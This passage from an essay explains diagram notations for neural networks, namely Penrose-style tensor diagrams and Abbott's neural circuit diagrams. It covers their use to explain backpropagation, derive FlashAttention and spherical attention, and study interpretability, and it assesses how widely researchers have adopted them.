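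But Penrose's notation covers only multiplication and addition. For a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, Taylor draws a bubble around everything the computer must calculate before that step. The boxes inside a bubble can still change order, but nothing can move across its edge.

### What the transformer figure leaves out

Abbott (2024), in *Neural Circuit Diagrams*, tries to extend such rules to whole networks. The paper's main example of a bad figure is the 2017 drawing of the transformer. According to Abbott, it leaves unclear where a head's queries, keys and values come from, how large the arrays are, and along which axis each operation acts. (An axis is one direction of an array, such as its rows.)

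The last omission matters for softmax, which turns scores into weights, because a box labelled "SoftMax" looks the same whether softmax acts along the rows or the columns of a table. Suppose the rows are two words' scores, (0, 1.1) and (0, 0). If softmax acts along the rows, the first word's weights are 0.25 and 0.75. If it acts along the columns, they are 0.5 and 0.75, which no longer add up to 1.

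Abbott relates this to a wider problem with reproducing research. In a 2019 study by Edward Raff, independent researchers could reproduce only 63.5 per cent of 255 machine learning papers without using the original code. Papers with more equations were harder to reproduce. This is evidence against the way papers currently use equations, but not evidence that diagrams would do better.

In a neural circuit diagram, data flows from left to right and each axis has its own wire, labelled with its size. Two wires of sizes 3 and 4 together represent a table of 12 numbers. A dashed line between them shows that they are two separate lists, with 7 numbers in total. In Penrose's notation, two boxes side by side always multiply, so there is no such line, and it is awkward to draw a network that copies its data and uses the copies separately. Abbott's dashed lines allow copying. When an operation repeats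 along an axis, that axis's wire passes over the operation's symbol, so a reader can see which axis softmax acts along.

Abbott uses the diagrams to explain why backpropagation is fast. One way to calculate derivatives is to start with a small change to the input and follow it forward to the loss. Finding the best direction in which to change the input means repeating this for every input number, which multiplies the time by the number of inputs. The diagram shows this repetition as an extra wire running over the whole calculation. Abbott then bends the wires, following the rules for linear operations, until the calculation starts at the loss and the extra wire is gone, which gives the diagram for backpropagation.

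Backpropagation saves multiplications in the same way as the example with A, B and v. Suppose a network has two layers that each turn 1000 numbers into 1000 numbers, followed by a loss. The derivatives form two 1000-by-1000 tables and a list of 1000 numbers. Combining the two tables first takes a billion multiplications, while starting from the list takes two million in total. Researchers had already used backpropagation for decades, and Abbott's redrawing explains the method without extending what it can do.

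### Deriving a fast attention algorithm

*FlashAttention on a Napkin* (Abbott and Zardini, 2024) applies the diagrams to the problem of computing attention quickly on a graphics processor, which has a large, slow memory and small, fast memories close to its computing units. For a text of 10,000 tokens, a head's table of attention weights has 100 million entries. A simple program writes this table to the slow memory and reads it back between steps. FlashAttention (Dao et al., 2022) avoids this by working on small pieces in fast memory. It made attention up to six times as fast as the standard PyTorch version, but its developers needed three versions over three years to make good use of newer hardware.

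Abbott and Zardini colour each wire by the memory that holds its data. Data has to move wherever the colour changes, and the sizes of the wires there give the amount moved. Writing a smaller number on a wire means processing the axis it represents in pieces. This is always allowed if the wire only passes over an operation. If the operation combines numbers along the wire, someone must first prove that it can be computed piece by piece while keeping a running result.

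Softmax followed by a weighted average passes this test. Suppose the exponentials of three scores are 1, 3 and 4, and the values to average are 10, 2 and 5. The program can process the first two and keep only two totals, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 × 10 + 3 × 2 = 16. Adding the third brings these to 8 and 36, and 36 / 8 = 4.5 is the correct average. Real programs also rescale the totals so that the exponentials do not become too large. Abbott and Zardini prove that an operation with this property keeps it when other steps come before or after, as long as the axis remains. They can therefore produce the outline of FlashAttention by adding the comparison of queries and keys, drawing in the remaining wires, and writing a smaller size on the query wire.

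Researchers can also use the diagrams to predict speed. For attention, halving the number of bytes per number can cut the data transferred by a factor of four, because each number takes half the space and the fast memory holds twice as many. For large matrix multiplications, the factor is about 2.8.

MIT's *Designing a new way to optimize complex coordinated systems* describes the method as simple enough to draw on the back of a napkin. That is true of the outline, but adapting it to a particular chip takes several more diagrams and a table of memory use. Abbott and Zardini calculate an ideal speed of 1.32 quadrillion operations per second, but they use a simplified model of the hardware that leaves out some delays. The third version of FlashAttention has reached 1.2 quadrillion in practice, and it handles data in a way that the diagrams could not yet express.

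An algorithm is also easier to derive once someone has found it. Abbott and Zardini themselves criticize intuitions that researchers form by looking back at successful methods. Their most useful contribution may be a hypothesis about existing programs. FlashAttention's third version uses about 75 per cent of the chip's capacity with 16-bit numbers and 60 per cent with 8-bit numbers. Abbott and Zardini show that both figures would be explained if softmax took about two thirds longer than its basic operations require. They offer small block sizes as another possible explanation and leave the testing to others.

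In the later paper *Accelerating Machine Learning Systems via Category Theory*, Abbott, Kamiya and colleagues (2025) did develop something new. They started from a diagram-based count of clock cycles, in which the exponentials in softmax took as long as the matrix multiplications when the numbers had 8 bits. They replaced softmax with dividing each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Scores of 3 and −4 then become 0.6 and −0.8, whereas softmax would give about 0.999 and 0.001. They proved that this method, which they call spherical attention, can also run in pieces. Because it keeps the signs, they proposed it for modelling genes that switch one another on or off.

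Their program ran up to 3.6 times as fast as PyTorch's attention, and came within 5 per cent of FlashAttention-2's speed on sequences of about 41,500 tokens. This is good evidence that the diagrams can guide the design of an efficient program. But the benchmark used random numbers, so it did not test whether a network with spherical attention learns anything useful about genes.

### Tensor diagrams in interpretability

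Taylor aimed to help people understand trained networks, not to make the networks faster. In Taylor's drawing of GPT-2, for example, only the attention pattern connects to the wire for positions in the text, so a reader can see at a glance that nothing else moves information between positions.

Taylor also uses the notation to build an induction head by hand. The first head's attention pattern is a table with ones just below the diagonal, so each position copies from the one before. The matching step uses a table with ones on the diagonal, which compares vectors without changing them. Given six random vectors repeated three times, this toy circuit attended to the right places. The example confirms that an induction head can be very simple, though Elhage and colleagues had already found real ones without tensor diagrams.

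A more promising line of work changes the network so that the notation fits. A bilinear layer multiplies pairs of weighted sums instead of replacing negative numbers with zero. One of its neurons might compute (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), which equals x₁² − x₂². A researcher can tell from the weights that the mixed terms cancel, without running the network on any input. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) reports that Pearce and colleagues found circuits this way, directly in the tensor that describes such a layer. But most deployed language models use a different kind of layer, so researchers have to train a bilinear model from scratch. The result also depends on the algebra of tensors, so researchers could obtain it without drawing a diagram.

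Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, uses tensor diagrams for networks designed to be interpretable. The largest example is the language model Steerling-8B, which takes 33 lines of code, each matching part of the drawing. Readers can immediately see from the diagram that the network is residual, which Barbiero counts as an advantage, but they could also see this in an ordinary sketch with a central line. Barbiero acknowledges that nonlinear steps need improvised symbols and that full models quickly become too large to draw in a conference paper, and proposes pairing small tensor diagrams with a coarser kind of drawing.

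### Few users so far

These notations have gained some users. Crescenzi's (2024) mathematics thesis, *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, devotes part of a chapter to neural circuit diagrams and compares them with a rival scheme. *FlashAttention on a Napkin* was a poster at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (Abbott and Zardini, 2026) presents programs that draw the diagrams and convert them into PyTorch code, and uses its framework to describe the language model DeepSeek-V3. Abbott and Zardini concede that the earlier diagrams had no formal version that a computer could analyse.

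Abbott is the first author of all four papers discussed here that develop neural circuit diagrams. Barbiero cites them but adapts Penrose's notation instead, and lists several other formal schemes. Anyone who wants an exact notation now has to choose among several, although Abbott argued in 2024 that a new standard would not add to the confusion because deep learning had none. Within interpretability, the underlying mathematics is underexplored, as the title of *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (2025) suggests. None of these works counts users the way Kaiser counted authors in the *Physical Review*.

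As with Feynman diagrams, personal contact seems to matter. Taylor learned tensor notation from a doctoral adviser who works on tensor networks in physics, and Abbott thanks a supervisor for pointing out the relevant mathematics. But neither notation has an equivalent of the Princeton postdocs who spread Feynman diagrams.

The physicists also had a stronger reason to learn diagrams, since they had no other reliable way to list their terms. Neural network researchers can have PyTorch calculate derivatives from a few lines of code. PyTorch also includes the rule for joining wires as a text command called einsum, so people can use the mathematics without drawing. Consistent with this explanation, formal diagrams have achieved the most in writing fast programs for graphics processors, where automatic tools still lag behind experts.

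Readers also have to know more to use an exact notation. Some of Marshall and colleagues' participants only wanted to decide whether a paper was worth reading, and a loose figure with familiar boxes is enough for that, even if two readers understand it differently. Feynman diagrams also worked for casual readers, who could take them for pictures of collisions. A tensor diagram means very little to someone who doesn't know the rules.

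An exact diagram of the architecture may not help much with interpretability's main question, which is what the numbers in a trained network represent. A tensor diagram of GPT-2 is equally correct before and after training, because it specifies only how the arrays combine. A picture of a dog's head beside a neuron is much less reliable, but it does suggest what the neuron represents.

The rules also don't determine what a reader will notice, because many arrangements of the same boxes and wires are equally valid. Taylor's first diagram of GPT-2 gave the residual stream no special prominence. Taylor then changed the symbol for addition so that the stream became a vertical backbone, much like the central line in the informal 2021 drawing.
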